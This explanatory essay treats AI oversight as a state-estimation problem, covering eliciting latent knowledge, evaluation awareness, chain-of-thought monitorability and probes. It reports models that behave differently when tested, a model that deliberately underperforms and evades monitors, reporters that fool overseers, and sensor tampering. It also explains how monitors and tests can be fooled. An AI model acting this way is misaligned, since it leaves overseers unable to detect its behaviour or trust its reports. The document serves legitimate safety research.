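Correct labels helped to a limited extent in both cases. With them, the model was still less even-handed than it had been before training on slanted articles. On the sums, the model learned to follow the label in six of nine training runs and kept agreeing with the user in the other three.

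In the first experiment, no article was balanced, so the only true information was the label's description of the slant. In the second, the truth came from the reward function, which used the correct sum. Agreeing with a wrong answer earned between 0.5 and 1.5 points, depending on the evaluator, while rejecting it always earned 1. So honesty already earned more with the less easily swayed evaluators in training, and the test label was meant to move the model further in the same direction.

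Both experiments used only cases that could be checked, by another language model, Claude Haiku 4.5, in the first and by arithmetic in the second. Harris and colleagues caution that a model closely related to the grader wrote the training articles, which may have inflated the scores. They describe the work as a proof of concept on simple, single-turn tasks. A harder limit is that someone has to write the labels. Trainers can label a political slant or a weakness for flattery that they have noticed, but not an error that they unknowingly share with the evaluator.

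## Can a language model's internal state be recovered from its outputs?

An overseer can use penalties and rewards to try to make a model's reports more truthful. The overseer can also take the reports as they are and infer the model's state from them, as an estimator does with sensor readings. To do this, the overseer first has to decide what counts as the state, because people use the word for at least three things in a language model.

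A language model's internal state can mean several things. It can mean the text in the model's *context window*, which the model processes each time it produces the next *token* (a word or part of a word). It can also mean the model's *activations*, the numbers that its network computes from that text. Overseers usually care most about the model's beliefs and aims, meaning what it treats as true and what it would try to bring about.

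Anyone with the full text and the model's weights can recover the activations by running the network again, but the text alone isn't enough because a printed word discards most of the detail behind it. For example, a model that always prints the highest-scoring word will print "yes" whether the scores for "yes" and "no" are 2 and 1 or 5 and 1. *Meanings and Feelings of Large Language Models* (Liu, Soatto and colleagues, 2024) points out that infinitely many internal states could produce each printed word. The paper reserves the term "mental state" for the activations, since the context window is only a copy of the text.

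Activations obtained by rerunning the network do not by themselves reveal the model's beliefs or aims. An aim concerns what a model would do in many situations, including ones it has never encountered, and the activations from one conversation cover only that conversation. *AI Deception* (Chen, Fang and colleagues, 2025) defines deception by its effects, so that nobody has to attribute an intention to the model. But one of its conditions is that the listener ends up with a belief that differs from the model's own, so applying the definition still requires knowing what the model believes. *Monitoring Latent World States in Language Models with Propositional Probes* (Feng, Russell and Steinhardt, 2025) looks for beliefs in the activations, on the hypothesis that a model represents its input faithfully even when its answer misreports that input.

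Some researchers define the state in a way that doesn't require recovering the model's internals. *CENTRY* (2026) treats an AI system as a black box and estimates a hidden state that helps predict the system's next interaction. Two systems with the same record of interactions would receive the same estimate, even if their aims differed.

### The context window as a state

Liu, Soatto and colleagues (2025), in *Observability of Latent States in Generative AI Models*, the published version of the 2024 preprint, write a language model as a dynamical system whose state is its context window. (This is not the Liu who studied power grids, but one of the co-authors, Tabuada, also worked on secure state estimation.) In the notation used for the cart, the system is:

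s(t) = φ(x(t))

y(t) = π(s(t))

x(t+1) = x(t) without its oldest token, followed by y(t)

The state x(t) is a list of c tokens. The network φ turns it into a list of scores s(t), one for each token in the vocabulary, and the rule π picks the token y(t) that the model outputs. The model then adds y(t) to the end of x(t) and drops the oldest token.

A language model's output becomes part of its state, unlike the cart's readings, which had no effect on the cart. After t steps, the last t tokens in the window are ones the model has printed, and after c steps the window contains nothing else. A reader who has seen all the output then knows the whole state. The proof needs no rank test and works for any network φ.

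Suppose a model's context window holds four tokens and the prompt is "is the bridge safe". The model prints "it is quite safe", and these four tokens replace the prompt in the window. A reader who saw only the output now knows what the window contains, but not what the prompt was, because "was the bridge safe" might have led to the same four words.

Control theorists call a system's current state *reconstructible* when it can be recovered from the outputs. Observability is stronger because it means recovering the initial state. Liu and colleagues describe current models as observable, but their corollary requires that the initial text also be visible. That condition makes the result almost a tautology, since someone who has read everything in the context window knows what is in it.

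The result is more useful for showing when it can fail. Companies often put instructions in a *system prompt*, which the model reads before the user's message and which the user may not see. In Liu and colleagues' model, the system prompt has its own slot and never drops out, so the window never fills with visible text. Even a hidden prompt that could drop out would take a long time to do so in a recent model such as GPT-5.4, which has a window of a million tokens.

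The guarantee also fails if the model feeds its scores back as numbers without first turning them into a word. Suppose a model keeps one hidden number, halves it at every step, and prints "yes" whenever it is positive. Starting values of 1 and 2 both produce "yes" forever, so the output can't distinguish them. Liu and colleagues prove that some models with non-verbal feedback are neither observable nor reconstructible. Their proof constructs a model that prints the same thing whatever its starting state, which shows that such feedback can hide the state completely but doesn't show that it usually does.

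### How much a hidden prompt conceals

Liu and colleagues then measured the problem in two real models, OpenAI's GPT-2 (2019) and Meta's LLaMA-2-7B (2023). Both are small and old by the standards of 2026.

The researchers first tested 100 different hidden prompts, each one token long. They took user prompts from sentences in a standard collection of text and had the model output its highest-scoring token at every step, for up to 100 steps. They then looked for the largest group of hidden prompts that led to exactly the same output. If the model were observable, every group would contain only one prompt.

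They repeated the test with three other kinds of hidden input. One was the average of ten random tokens, a vector that corresponds to no word. The other two were memories that change as the model runs. A one-step memory stores a blend of the m highest-scoring tokens from the previous step, and a fading memory stores a weighted average over all previous steps. For the memories, the user knows the starting point but not m, which could be anything from 1 to 20.

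| What the user doesn't know | Largest indistinguishable group, GPT-2 | Largest indistinguishable group, LLaMA-2-7B |
|---|---|---|
| A fixed hidden token | 35% | 20% |
| A fixed hidden vector | 70% | 15% |
| The setting of a one-step memory | 80% | 30% |

The fading memory was not observable either. In one example with the one-step memory, GPT-2 gave the same answer for every setting from 3 to 19.

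Ten output tokens can take more values than there are ways to choose ten tokens to average, so the outputs were long enough in principle to identify the hidden input. Yet for GPT-2, even 100 output tokens left 70% of the hidden vectors in a single indistinguishable group. The information is lost when the model picks a token, because a hidden input can change all the scores without changing which one is highest, leaving the printed text the same.

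The percentages describe the worst case, so they don't measure how often a user could guess the hidden prompt. If the largest group contains 35 of 100 prompts, the other 65 might all produce different outputs, or they might fall into two more large groups. A user's best guess would be right 66% of the time in the first case and 3% in the second.

They also depend on the rule for picking tokens. Most chatbots pick at random in proportion to the model's probabilities, a case Liu and colleagues left to later work. Random picking could help the user tell hidden prompts apart. If "yes" has a probability of 60% under one hidden prompt and 90% under another, a model that always prints the most likely word prints "yes" under both. A model that picks at random would print it about 60 times in 100 under the first prompt and about 90 under the second, so a user who could repeat the question would soon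 see the difference.

The user can also narrow down the hidden state by choosing a better query. Liu and colleagues searched for the query that makes GPT-2's next-token probabilities differ as much as possible from one hidden token to another. With 1,000 possible hidden tokens, this query cut the largest group that couldn't be told apart to about 1% of them, or around ten tokens. It outperformed every handwritten query they tried, including a direct request to print the first token. Like the secret test signals that expose a replayed recording, the query disturbs the system instead of only observing it.

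An ordinary user could not have typed this query, because it was a vector, not a word, and finding it required the model's weights. It worked well against hidden vectors but poorly against the two kinds of memory. It is an open question whether a better query could reduce every group to a single member.

In all these experiments, the state is hidden from the user but not from the company that runs the model. Each hidden prompt corresponded to one path through the model's internal states, so whoever writes the prompt controls a path that the user can't see. Liu and colleagues also showed that a hidden prompt can leave the beginning of a response unchanged and alter what follows. A developer who has the prompt and the weights can recompute every internal state, but still doesn't know what the model would do in other circumstances.

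### Tests that a model can recognise

In the preprint *On the Limits of Behavioral Alignment*, Santos-Grueiro (2026) asks whether behavioural tests can recover a model's policy, which here means how it would reply in every possible conversation. A model is *evaluation-aware* if its replies depend on a cue correlated with being tested, such as the format of the questions, whether or not it understands what the cue means.

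The theorem assumes that the evaluator observes a finite set of conversations, that policies may depend on cues correlated with testing, and that at least two policies give the same replies in every conversation the evaluator can observe but differ elsewhere. No test confined to those conversations can therefore tell the two policies apart.

The proof starts from the probability of a conversation, which is the product of the probabilities of the evaluator's messages and the model's replies, averaged over the cues that might be present. The evaluator's messages have the same probabilities under both policies, and by assumption so do the model's replies. Every possible test record is therefore equally likely under both policies, just as an undetectable attack produces readings that an honest system could have produced.

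This is correct, but the conclusion follows almost entirely from the third assumption. If two policies agree on everything the evaluator can see, the evaluator can't distinguish them. The assumption about cues isn't needed, because the conclusion also holds for a model that fails on one untested question and has no idea that anyone is testing it.

Evaluation awareness undermines the usual way of dealing with finite testing, which is to sample test cases at random. If testers draw 3,000 cases at random from the situations a model will meet in use, and it fails in none of them, they can be 95% confident that its failure rate is below 0.1%. This limits the harm they should expect from the model, even though they haven't identified its policy. The calculation is invalid if the model can recognise the tests, because its behaviour in the sample no longer represents its behaviour in use, and adding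 another 30,000 recognisable cases would not fix that.

Santos-Grueiro also derives a limit on how much a model's behaviour can differ between tests and real use, based on how much information the available cues give about which situation it is in. In a related calculation, where tests and real use are equally common, the frequency of any behaviour can differ by at most 10 percentage points if the best possible guess from those cues is right 55% of the time. If the guess is right 90% of the time, the limit is 80 points.

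Making tests resemble real use therefore works, but a small gap can still be dangerous. Suppose that tests and real cases are equally common, and that 10% of real cases contain some detail that never occurs in a test. A model's best guess about whether it is being tested would be right only 55% of the time, but it could still behave perfectly in every test and badly in that 10% of real cases.

### Two constructed examples

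The preprint illustrates the theorem with agents crossing a grid that contains deadly lava. In the tests, guardrails are always visible. In deployment, they appear only half the time. One agent avoids lava everywhere, while the other takes a risky shortcut when there are few guardrails. Over 100,000 simulated episodes in each setting, their failure rates were:

| Agent | In testing | In deployment |
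|---|---|---|
| Always careful | 0.009% | 0.024% |
| Careful near guardrails | 0.008% | 48.381% |

The difference doesn't show up in the test results. But the second agent must fail in nearly every layout without guardrails, so a tester who removed them a few times would find the problem. The example is persuasive only if the tester doesn't know which cue matters, as is probably true with a language model.

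For the other example, Santos-Grueiro fine-tuned Llama-3.2-3B-Instruct, a small open model, to print a "refuse" label when the system prompt announced an evaluation and a "comply" label when it announced deployment, regardless of what the user requested. The model printed the correct label every time under both system prompts on requests it had not seen in training.

It did much worse when Santos-Grueiro reworded the system prompts but kept their meaning. It gave the intended label in only 15.9% of 2,880 trials.

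| Meaning of the reworded prompt | "Refuse" | "Comply" | No valid label |
|---|---|---|---|
| Evaluation | 458 | 0 | 982 |
| Deployment | 501 | 1 | 938 |

The model refused slightly more often when the prompt indicated deployment than when it indicated evaluation. It had evidently learned to respond to particular wording, not to recognise evaluation in general. Santos-Grueiro treats the collapse as further evidence that test results reveal little about a policy. The collapse also suggests that this policy would be easy to expose, since any tester who varied the wording would see the behaviour change.

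Santos-Grueiro presents the model only as proof that such policies exist, and states that good behaviour in tests does not imply deception. One objection to the theorem is that training favours simple policies, so a policy with a special rule for tests should be rare. Santos-Grueiro goes beyond the existence claim in replying that about 1,500 training examples were enough to produce one. But those examples explicitly rewarded the special rule. They show that a network can easily learn the rule when trained to do so, but not how often ordinary training produces it by accident.

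The theorem doesn't settle that either, because two policies can be indistinguishable in tests without being equally likely. If an overseer thought before testing that a consistently safe policy was 20 times as likely as one that is safe only in tests, a perfect test record leaves the ratio at 20 to 1. The record does rule out policies that misbehave in tests, but the overseer needs other evidence to change the ratio between the policies that remain.

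### Evidence of evaluation awareness in current models

Bengio, Clare and colleagues (2026) write in the *International AI Safety Report* that it has become more common for models to distinguish tests from real use, and warn that dangerous capabilities could therefore go undetected before release. According to the news site Forkast, the evaluation group Apollo Research found evaluation awareness in 41.1% of samples from OpenAI's GPT-6 Astra reasoning at high effort.

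The frequency with which a model writes about how it will be graded, rewarded or monitored does not measure how often it behaves differently as a result. OpenAI's *GPT-6 Astra System Card* (2026) calls such written reasoning "metagaming" and uses "oversight gaming" for cases in which the model acts on that reasoning in a way that undermines the meaning of the test. A model that remarks that a task looks artificial and then does it normally has engaged only in metagaming.

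OpenAI measures metagaming by what the model writes, so its count leaves out cases where the model recognises a test without writing about it. If a later model mentioned tests half as often, it might be recognising fewer of them or writing about them less. Six days after publishing the card, OpenAI added a warning that an absence of observed failures does not establish that the model is reliable in other settings, which is close to Santos-Grueiro's conclusion.

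### Written reasoning as a measurement

Much of this evidence comes from the model's chain of thought, which differs from its final answer because the model uses it to reach that answer. Each reasoning token enters the context window, and the network reads it when computing the next one. When a problem is too hard to solve in a single pass, the model has to store its intermediate steps somewhere, most likely in the context window. A monitor that reads these steps therefore observes part of the computation rather than a report written afterwards, such as a confession.

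This advantage depends on the model needing the text. If it can do a task without writing anything down, its written reasoning can omit anything. The advantage would also shrink if developers let models carry intermediate results forward as numbers, the non-verbal feedback that Liu and colleagues found could hide the state. Forkast reports that Buck Shlegeris, head of the research group Redwood Research, has warned that scaling up this kind of "opaque recurrence" could destroy the ability to monitor written reasoning.

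Gizmodo notes that several OpenAI researchers co-wrote a 2025 paper that called the chain of thought a valuable but "fragile" way to monitor AI agents. OpenAI later tested whether reasoning models could control what they wrote in their chains of thought and reported that the models struggled to do so, a reassuring result for monitoring.

OpenAI's *Safety overview* (2026), published with GPT-6 Astra in September, reports that the model is harder to monitor than its predecessor, GPT-5.6 Sol. Astra has more control over its chain of thought and is less likely to write anything incriminating there. When testers pushed it to evade monitoring, it could deliberately underperform in evaluations without being caught.

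OpenAI found no sign that Astra hides reasoning inside text that appears to be about something else, and infers from this that the risk of evasion may be mostly confined to tasks that need little reasoning. This fits the argument that hard problems force a model to write things down. However, the system card also reports lower monitorability at most output lengths, as quoted in The Stack's *OpenAI admits "monitorability" has tumbled for its new Astra model*, so the decline is evidently not limited to short answers. Both findings can be true, because a long output doesn't always mean a hard problem.

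When testers ask Astra to evade a monitor, they know what it is doing, so they can count how often the monitor misses it. These tests measure whether Astra can evade the monitor, but they provide little evidence of how often it would try without being asked.

When a model becomes harder to monitor, a clean record is weaker evidence that it behaved well. Suppose that one task in ten involves sabotage and that the monitor never raises a false alarm. If the monitor catches 90% of sabotage, about 1% of the tasks that pass still involve it. If the monitor catches only half, the figure is about 5%. An incriminating passage is strong evidence of sabotage in either case.

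The same problem affects comparisons between models. In a simulation of more than 54,000 internal coding tasks, Astra received about half as many flags for serious misaligned behaviour as Sol. The number of flags depends on both how often a model misbehaves and how much of its misbehaviour the monitor catches. Astra might have misbehaved half as often, or just as often with half the chance of detection. In OpenAI's other alignment tests, Astra was also less likely than Sol to violate security and safety restrictions, which favours the explanation that it misbehaved less, but the model might recognise those tests too.

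One way to separate the explanations is to judge the model only by its actions and ignore its reasoning. Forkast reports that Astra is easier than Sol to monitor by actions alone. A model can delete a file or make an unauthorised payment without mentioning it in its reasoning, but a log outside its control will still record the action. However, the log only covers what has already happened, so if a model is waiting for a different situation to act, there will be nothing yet to record.

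## How does eliciting latent knowledge restate the estimation problem?

If a system can falsify every sensor and every log of its actions, the overseer needs another source of evidence. One candidate is the system's own information about what it falsified. In the Alignment Research Center report *Eliciting latent knowledge*, Christiano, Cotra and Xu (2021) ask how to train a model to report facts that its predictions rely on but that nobody outside can check. This problem is usually called ELK.

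### The vault and the camera

*Eliciting Latent Knowledge* uses the example of the SmartVault, a building full of sensors and motors that protects a diamond. The AI that operates it has a *predictor*, a neural network that predicts what the camera will show next, given the video so far and a proposed sequence of actions. People, or a model that imitates their judgments, rate how good the predicted video looks. A search procedure runs many action sequences through the predictor, and the AI carries out the one whose video gets the best rating.

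People can understand simple plans, but they can judge a complicated plan only by its predicted video. Some complicated plans might let a thief take the diamond and put a picture of it in front of the camera. The search might choose such a plan because its predicted video would look perfect.

To predict that video correctly, the predictor must have inferred that the camera would stop showing the real room. Christiano and colleagues call such information *latent knowledge*. They don't define knowledge formally, but one of their criteria is that part of the predictor's computation tracks the fact and improves its predictions.

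*Eliciting Latent Knowledge* describes adding cameras as sensible but not enough. A capable search might find a plan that fools all of them, and the overseer would have to keep adding cameras to keep up with their own security system. The report favors asking the predictor whether the video is genuine.

### Two reporters with the same training score

"Eliciting Latent Knowledge" adds a second output to the predictor, the *reporter*, which reads the predictor's internal variables and answers questions such as "Is the diamond still on the pedestal?" The obvious way to train the reporter is to collect scenes that people understand completely, including some with clumsy tampering, and reward answers that match the human labels, in the hope that it will also answer correctly about scenes that people don't understand.

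Christiano and colleagues describe two reporters that this training could produce. The *direct translator* converts the predictor's variables into human terms. For example, if the predictor records what is at each point in space, the translator finds the diamond among those points and reports whether it is inside the vault. The *human simulator* uses only the predicted video and the actions, and reports what a person who saw them would conclude.

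| Is the diamond in the room? | Direct translator | Human simulator | Human label |
|---|---|---|---|
| Diamond in place | Yes | Yes | Yes |
| Thief leaves an empty pedestal in view | No | No | No |
| Thief uses an obvious fake | No | No | No |
| Thief tampers with the camera undetectably | No | Yes | Yes, if anyone labelled it |

The training scenes are all of the first three kinds, so both reporters get a perfect score on them, however many we add. Which reporter results from training depends on the learning algorithm's *inductive bias*, its tendency to find some solutions rather than others that fit the data equally well.

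### What a few wrong labels do

The tie holds only if the labels are perfect. Suppose people label 10,000 training scenes and mislabel 100 of them, always because a certain reflection looks like a diamond. Training penalises the direct translator for giving the true answer in those 100 scenes, so it favours the human simulator, which repeats the labellers' mistake.

More careful labelling reduces the simulator's advantage but doesn't reverse it. With ten mistakes instead of 100, the translator's error falls to 0.1%, while the simulator's stays at zero because it now simulates more careful people. As with an auditor's errors, only predictable mistakes give the simulator this advantage, since random slips add the same error to both reporters on average.

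Penalising some other feature of the reporter during training could still lead to the translator being selected. If the penalty is larger for the simulator than for the translator by the equivalent of 0.5% more errors, the simulator still has the lower total loss when people mislabel 1% of scenes, but the translator has the lower loss when they mislabel 0.1%. Christiano and colleagues therefore set label errors aside and first look for a penalty that favours the translator when the labels are perfect. They expect any such penalty to still work when there are a few mistakes.

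They also suggest ways to reduce the mistakes, such as penalising an answer only when a person is confident that another is better, and rechecking the few labels that influence the reporter most. If training needs only 10,000 labels, an error rate of one in 100,000 gives about a 90% chance that all of them are correct.

### Better labels produce a better simulator

In one proposal, a person operates the vault, tries to fool the human observer, and then labels the scene in the observer's place. Suppose that people could think of 100 weaknesses in the camera's software. The operator exploits number 9, while the observer thinks only of numbers 7, 12 and 90 and sees nothing wrong. A reporter that simulates the observer then gives the wrong answer and is penalized.

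But a reporter that simulates an observer who checks all 100 weaknesses loses none. It fails only when the AI finds a weakness that no person would think of, perhaps one that depends on unfamiliar physics. No human operator could have deliberately put such a case in the training data.

AI assistants could teach people about more weaknesses, and the reporter could then simulate those better-informed people. Christiano and colleagues see a gap even if the assistants are honest. Training a network to predict something may take much less work than explaining it to people, so the predictor could use facts that the assistants haven't had time to explain. If people instead adopted whatever model of the world predicted best, that model might have no variable for "diamond", and they would again have to work out what its variables mean.

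### The same problem in the terms of estimation theory

The predictor acts as an estimator. *Eliciting latent knowledge*, Gerlach's notice for a talk by Christiano, gives an example similar to the cart example, in which a video model infers the positions and velocities of objects to predict the next frame.

| Estimation theory | The vault |
|---|---|
| State | What is really in the room |
| Measurements | Camera images |
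| State estimate | The predictor's latent variables |
| Map from the estimate to the quantity that the overseer wants | The reporter, which training has to find |

Suppose the camera watches the cart at true position p, and tampering adds an offset b, so the image shows the cart at p + b. The cart's estimator could not separate p from b. The predictor may be able to, because it also receives the actions and can infer their effect on the camera. The direct translator reports p, and the human simulator reports p + b.

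If the reporter is linear, its answer is w₁p + w₂b. Training scenes without tampering have b = 0, so their labels fix w₁ at 1 but leave w₂ undetermined. The training states (10,0), (13,0) and (16,0) fail the rank test because they are multiples of one another, so they give only one independent equation for two unknown weights. Reporters that differ only in w₂ form an indistinguishable set, like the initial positions that a velocity sensor could not tell apart.

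For a linear reporter, a single tampered scene would set w₂ to 0 if its label were correct and to 1 if someone took the label from the camera image. A neural network is more flexible and can report p when a person would notice the tampering and p + b otherwise, so no scene that people label correctly rules out the human simulator.

The comparison with estimation theory fails for the reporter because nobody assigns meanings to the variables of a trained network. The engineer who models the cart decides that the first variable is position and the second is velocity, so anyone who has the estimate can read it. Christiano and colleagues admit in a footnote that they can't specify precisely what the translating functions should do, or even why such functions should exist. Their intuition is that the predictor and the human model both correspond to the same reality, so one could in principle translate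 between them through it.

An overseer can therefore have a perfect state estimate and be unable to use it. More or better sensors let people label more scenes correctly, but they don't determine how the reporter answers in the rest. A researcher who examines the activations directly has the same difficulty, because a variable that seems to track the diamond might instead track whether a person would believe the diamond is there.

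### A predictor with nothing to hide

Nothing in the basic example is trying to deceive anyone, and none of its parts has a strategic sensor's bias. The predictor is trained only to predict video accurately, so it predicts a false image whenever the camera would show one. The search picks the plan whose predicted video looks best, and the reporter is trained to match the labels. The human simulator is closer to the source that reported what a mistaken auditor believed.

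Giving the predictor an incentive to be honest would achieve nothing, because its training gives it no objective that depends on what the overseer believes. But the overseer can run the predictor on any number of scenes and treat its internal variables as a by-product of prediction.

The problem is harder if the predictor pursues goals. Christiano and colleagues discuss *learned optimizers*, networks that have learned to search for good actions or to build models while running. Such a network may detect that a question could never have appeared in training and answer it differently. Its knowledge may also be in an inner model that it builds anew for each problem, in which case the reporter would have to solve a second ELK problem inside the first. And if the network benefits from misleading the overseer, its activations are measurements from a strategic source. Christiano and colleagues expected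 to fail in this case without further research. Most later experiments have not tested it because, as *Towards Robust Model Organisms for Eliciting Latent Knowledge* (2026) notes, researchers tried their elicitation techniques on models that were not built to resist them.

### Penalties that might favour the translator

If labels can't separate the two reporters, training could instead use a *regularizer*, a penalty on some feature of how the human simulator works. Christiano and colleagues reject a regularizer if they can describe any predictor for which it fails, however unlikely. Their counterexamples show that a regularizer isn't guaranteed to work, but not that it would fail on a real network.

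The human simulator has to contain everything people use to interpret a video, while the direct translator only has to locate a few concepts in the predictor. This suggests penalising complex reporters, for instance in proportion to the sum of their squared weights. But the translator gets more complex as the predictor's variables get further from human concepts, while the simulator stays the same size. For example, if the predictor describes the room atom by atom, the translator needs a long definition of a diamond.

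In the cart example, the reporter's answer depends on how the predictor stores its information. If the predictor's variables are p and b, the linear reporter with the smallest weights that fits the untampered scenes has weights of 1 and 0, so it reports p, as the direct translator does. If the predictor instead stores the camera reading m = p + b in place of p, it contains the same information and makes the same predictions. The smallest weights are again 1 and 0, but the reporter now gives m, the human simulator's answer.

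A second regularizer penalises the reporter for its own computation plus the computation needed to produce the variables it reads. This is meant to favour the translator over the human simulator, which needs the video, and the predictor computes the video last. Suppose a thief puts a fake picture in front of the camera and the picture later tears. The translator can answer as soon as the predictor has computed that the theft happened, but the simulator can't answer until the predictor has computed whether a person would see the tear.

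The counterexample is a thief who first rigs the camera perfectly and only then decides whether to steal. Once the camera is rigged, people are certain to believe the diamond is safe, but whether they will be right still depends on the thief's decision. The simulator can answer first, so the penalty favours it.

The overseer could also check whether answers are consistent across many scenes. Suppose the vault stops 1% of robberies and some harmless-looking action raises the chance of successful tampering to 49%. People don't know the action matters and think tampering is as rare as a successful defence. After this action, the direct translator reports tampering in 49% of scenes and a safe diamond in 1%, with no connection between the two.

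The camera shows a diamond in about half of the scenes. The human simulator treats tampering and a safe diamond as equally likely explanations, so it reports each in about 25% of all scenes. If the two reports were unrelated, they would appear together in about 6% of scenes, but they almost never do. An overseer could penalise this odd pattern.

A reporter could pass the check by adjusting its answers until the pattern disappeared. Christiano and colleagues suspect that it could do this with little computation, using a model only slightly larger than the human one to find out where people are wrong. With a large enough predictor, this would take less computation than translating honestly. They call their argument "very far from watertight", so this kind of check remains an open approach.

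For a real system, the proposal is to train many reporters with different data and penalties, and to investigate if even one reports tampering. As with falsified sensors, a single honest reporter is enough to reveal a disagreement, though it would lose a majority vote. The method still needs at least one reporter that detects the tampering.

### The prize

In early 2022, the Alignment Research Center invited the public to propose training strategies. According to its *Prizes for ELK proposals*, a winning entry had to overcome every counterexample already published, but did not have to solve the problem. Its *ELK prize results* reports 197 proposals, 32 prizes of $5,000 to $20,000 and 24 honourable mentions of $1,000, for a total of $274,000. The organisers had counterexamples to all the main families of proposals, and most entries explored approaches the organisers had already considered.

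One winning proposal required the reporter's answers to change gradually. Suppose a thief puts up a screen showing a false image, and does it faster at each attempt until the screen goes up between two camera frames. The last two attempts are almost identical, so the direct translator gives almost identical answers, but the human simulator switches from "stolen" to "safe" because the camera no longer records the screen going up. To penalise abrupt changes, however, the overseer has to know which scenes are similar. If the predictor stores its knowledge as sentences, adding "not" barely alters its variables but completely changes what they describe, so even an honest reporter's answers would jump.

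Many entrants suggested rewarding the reporter when its answers helped a second AI, for example to guess the predictor's internal variables. The human simulator's answers leave out most of the information in the predictor, so they should be less useful. However, a reporter could encode information for the second AI in its wording, or in its answers to questions that people can't check, such as what is happening on the far side of the moon. Its answers would then help the second AI even though they were false as a human would read them.

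Another family of proposals resembles the later experiment in which Harris and colleagues labelled each training example with the evaluator's weaknesses. In these proposals, the trainers number their evaluators from careless to careful, train the model on all of their judgements, and then ask for the answer that an evaluator with a much higher number would approve. The Alignment Research Center objected that the model might learn how the labels were produced instead of the trend towards truth. No evaluator in training had such a high number, so the model might treat it as a typing error and answer accordingly. Harris and colleagues used small, checkable tasks, which don't settle whether this would happen on harder ones.

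### A test with code instead of diamonds

*Benchmarks for Detecting Measurement Tampering* (Roger, Greenblatt and colleagues, 2023) tests a version of the vault problem on language models. Each example in its datasets has a text, several yes-or-no measurements and a true outcome that the detector never sees in training. The *trusted* set contains easy cases in which every measurement is correct. The *untrusted* set includes some cases in which every measurement is positive but the true outcome is negative. The detector has to distinguish these *fake positives* from real ones.

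In one of the four datasets, each text is a short Python program in which a protector and a robber act on a vault, represented by a list that initially contains a diamond object. Three measurements check whether the vault's contents are shiny enough and hard enough, and whether the printed description includes the word "Diamond". In one fake positive, the protector's code replaces the functions that report shine and print the description, and the robber then swaps the diamond for an equally hard rock, so all three checks still pass.

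The training data has 5,000 trusted programs and 20,000 untrusted ones. Of the untrusted programs, 40% are real positives and 10% are fake, so trusting three positive measurements would be wrong one time in five. In the fake cases, every sensor is falsified (q equals p), so comparing the measurements with one another cannot distinguish them from real positives. The detector has to use the program text, what a pretrained model has learned about code, and the trusted examples.

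Roger and colleagues score detectors by AUROC, which here is the chance that a random real positive gets a higher score than a random fake one. The equivalent of a human simulator is a detector that perfectly predicts whether all the measurements will be positive. It gives real and fake positives the same score, so its AUROC is 0.5, the same as guessing. Roger and colleagues also trained a model on the true outcomes to show how well a detector could do with that information in training.

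Their techniques beat simple baselines on most of the datasets but fell short of the best possible performance. This was early evidence that the problem was neither hopeless nor trivial for models of that period. The researchers built the tampering into the datasets instead of training an AI to tamper, so the results provide little evidence about tampering that an AI has optimised to escape a detector.

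### From answers to reasons

An appendix to the 2021 report describes the approach that Christiano and colleagues then found most exciting, which was to examine why a reporter's answers are consistent with one another. The direct translator's answers are consistent because the predictor's variables are, while the human simulator's are consistent because it searches for a story that a person would accept. A training process that could distinguish these reasons could favour the translator, but Christiano and colleagues conceded that they had no good account of what a "reason" is.

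The Alignment Research Center later worked on this gap, and described formalising the *presumption of independence* as an open problem "currently central" to its approach to ELK. The presumption is that two quantities are unrelated until someone gives a reason to think otherwise. A *heuristic explanation* supplies such reasons. It accounts for a pattern in a network's behaviour without proving that the pattern always holds, and new information can overturn the explanation.

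In the trusted set of the Python vault example, half of the programs leave the diamond in place, so each of the three measurements is positive half the time. If the measurements were independent, all three would be positive in one program out of eight. Instead, all three are positive in one out of two, because they all depend on whether the diamond is in place. In the fake positive described above, all three are positive because the code has tampered with each one separately.

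*Mechanistic anomaly detection* would flag that case. It looks for an explanation of the model's behaviour on trusted examples and raises an alarm when the same behaviour occurs in a new case that the explanation doesn't cover. This is like a residual check applied to the model's reasoning instead of its measurements. It could catch falsifications that leave the ordinary residual at zero, without requiring the overseer to translate the predictor's variables into human concepts. But the alarm may also sound when the vault protects the diamond in a legitimate but unfamiliar way. The method also needs trusted examples that are free of tampering and an explanation detailed enough to distinguish one cause from another.

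In 2021, Christiano put the chance that ELK is solvable in the worst case at perhaps 50%, and the centre hoped for significant progress by the end of 2022. The agenda was still meeting difficulties in May 2025, when David Matolcsi published "Obstacles in ARC's agenda: Low Probability Estimation", which LessWrong lists under *eliciting latent knowledge*. Low probability estimation means calculating how often a network will do something too rare to appear in any practical number of samples. If it worked, it could put an upper limit on how often rare failures happen, including those that testing would miss.

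Other researchers were still trying to define the problem in 2026. *The Impossibility of Eliciting Latent Knowledge* (Friedl, Ward and colleagues, 2026) formulates it with causal influence diagrams, which show how an agent's training environment relates to the agent's picture of the world. The paper uses them to define honesty and to separate the variables a person can observe from the latent ones. It shows that, under certain circumstances, developers can give an agent an incentive to answer honestly by providing correct feedback in training. In the vault, however, people can give correct feedback only about scenes they understand, and the human simulator also answers questions about those scenes correctly.

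## Do measurements of a model's internals settle what it knows?

Researchers can read a model's activations, the numbers inside the network, without a finished reporter. They fit a *probe*, a small classifier that reads one property from the activations, such as the truth of a statement. This gives an overseer an extra sensor that reads the model's internals instead of its printed text. An engineer who adds a sensor to the cart knows what it measures and can write its row of the matrix C. For a probe, an algorithm fits that row to labelled examples, so the probe may measure any property that matches the labels.

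Most probes are linear. Researchers run the model on a set of examples and record its activations at one layer, a long list of numbers h. The probe then computes

score = w·h + b

by multiplying each number by a weight, summing the results and adding a constant b. Logistic regression chooses the weights so that examples with one label get high scores and the others get low ones. The model itself doesn't change, and scoring a new example costs very little. Researchers usually test the probe on examples they held back and report the AUROC, where 0.5 is again no better than guessing.

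A high AUROC shows that the activations contain something correlated with the label in the examples tested, but that may not be the property the label names.

### Two labels that agree in training

*The Truth Was Never Gone* (Jayabahu, 2026) tested this with a simple game. The system prompt states a secret bit, for instance that an access flag is set to 1. A user who claims to be an ally or a rival then asks for its value. The model should give an ally the true bit and a rival the opposite one. The model answers with a letter, and each question assigns new letters to 0 and 1, so a probe can't succeed just by reading which symbol comes next.

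| User | True bit | Prescribed answer |
|---|---|---|
| Ally | 0 | 0 |
| Ally | 1 | 1 |
| Rival | 0 | 1 |
| Rival | 1 | 0 |

An overseer who wants a truth probe might fit it on ally trials, where the model answers honestly. But the true bit and the prescribed answer match on every ally trial, which Jayabahu calls *perfect aliasing*, so adding more of these trials doesn't help tell the two apart.

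Suppose the activations contain both the truth t and the prescribed answer a, each written as +1 or −1. A linear probe's score is then w₁t + w₂a. On ally trials a equals t, so the score is (w₁ + w₂)t, and fitting the labels requires only that w₁ + w₂ be positive. On rival trials a equals −t, so the score is (w₁ − w₂)t. If w₂ is the larger weight, the probe ranks every rival trial backwards. Similarly, scenes without tampering left one of the weights in the vault's reporter undetermined.

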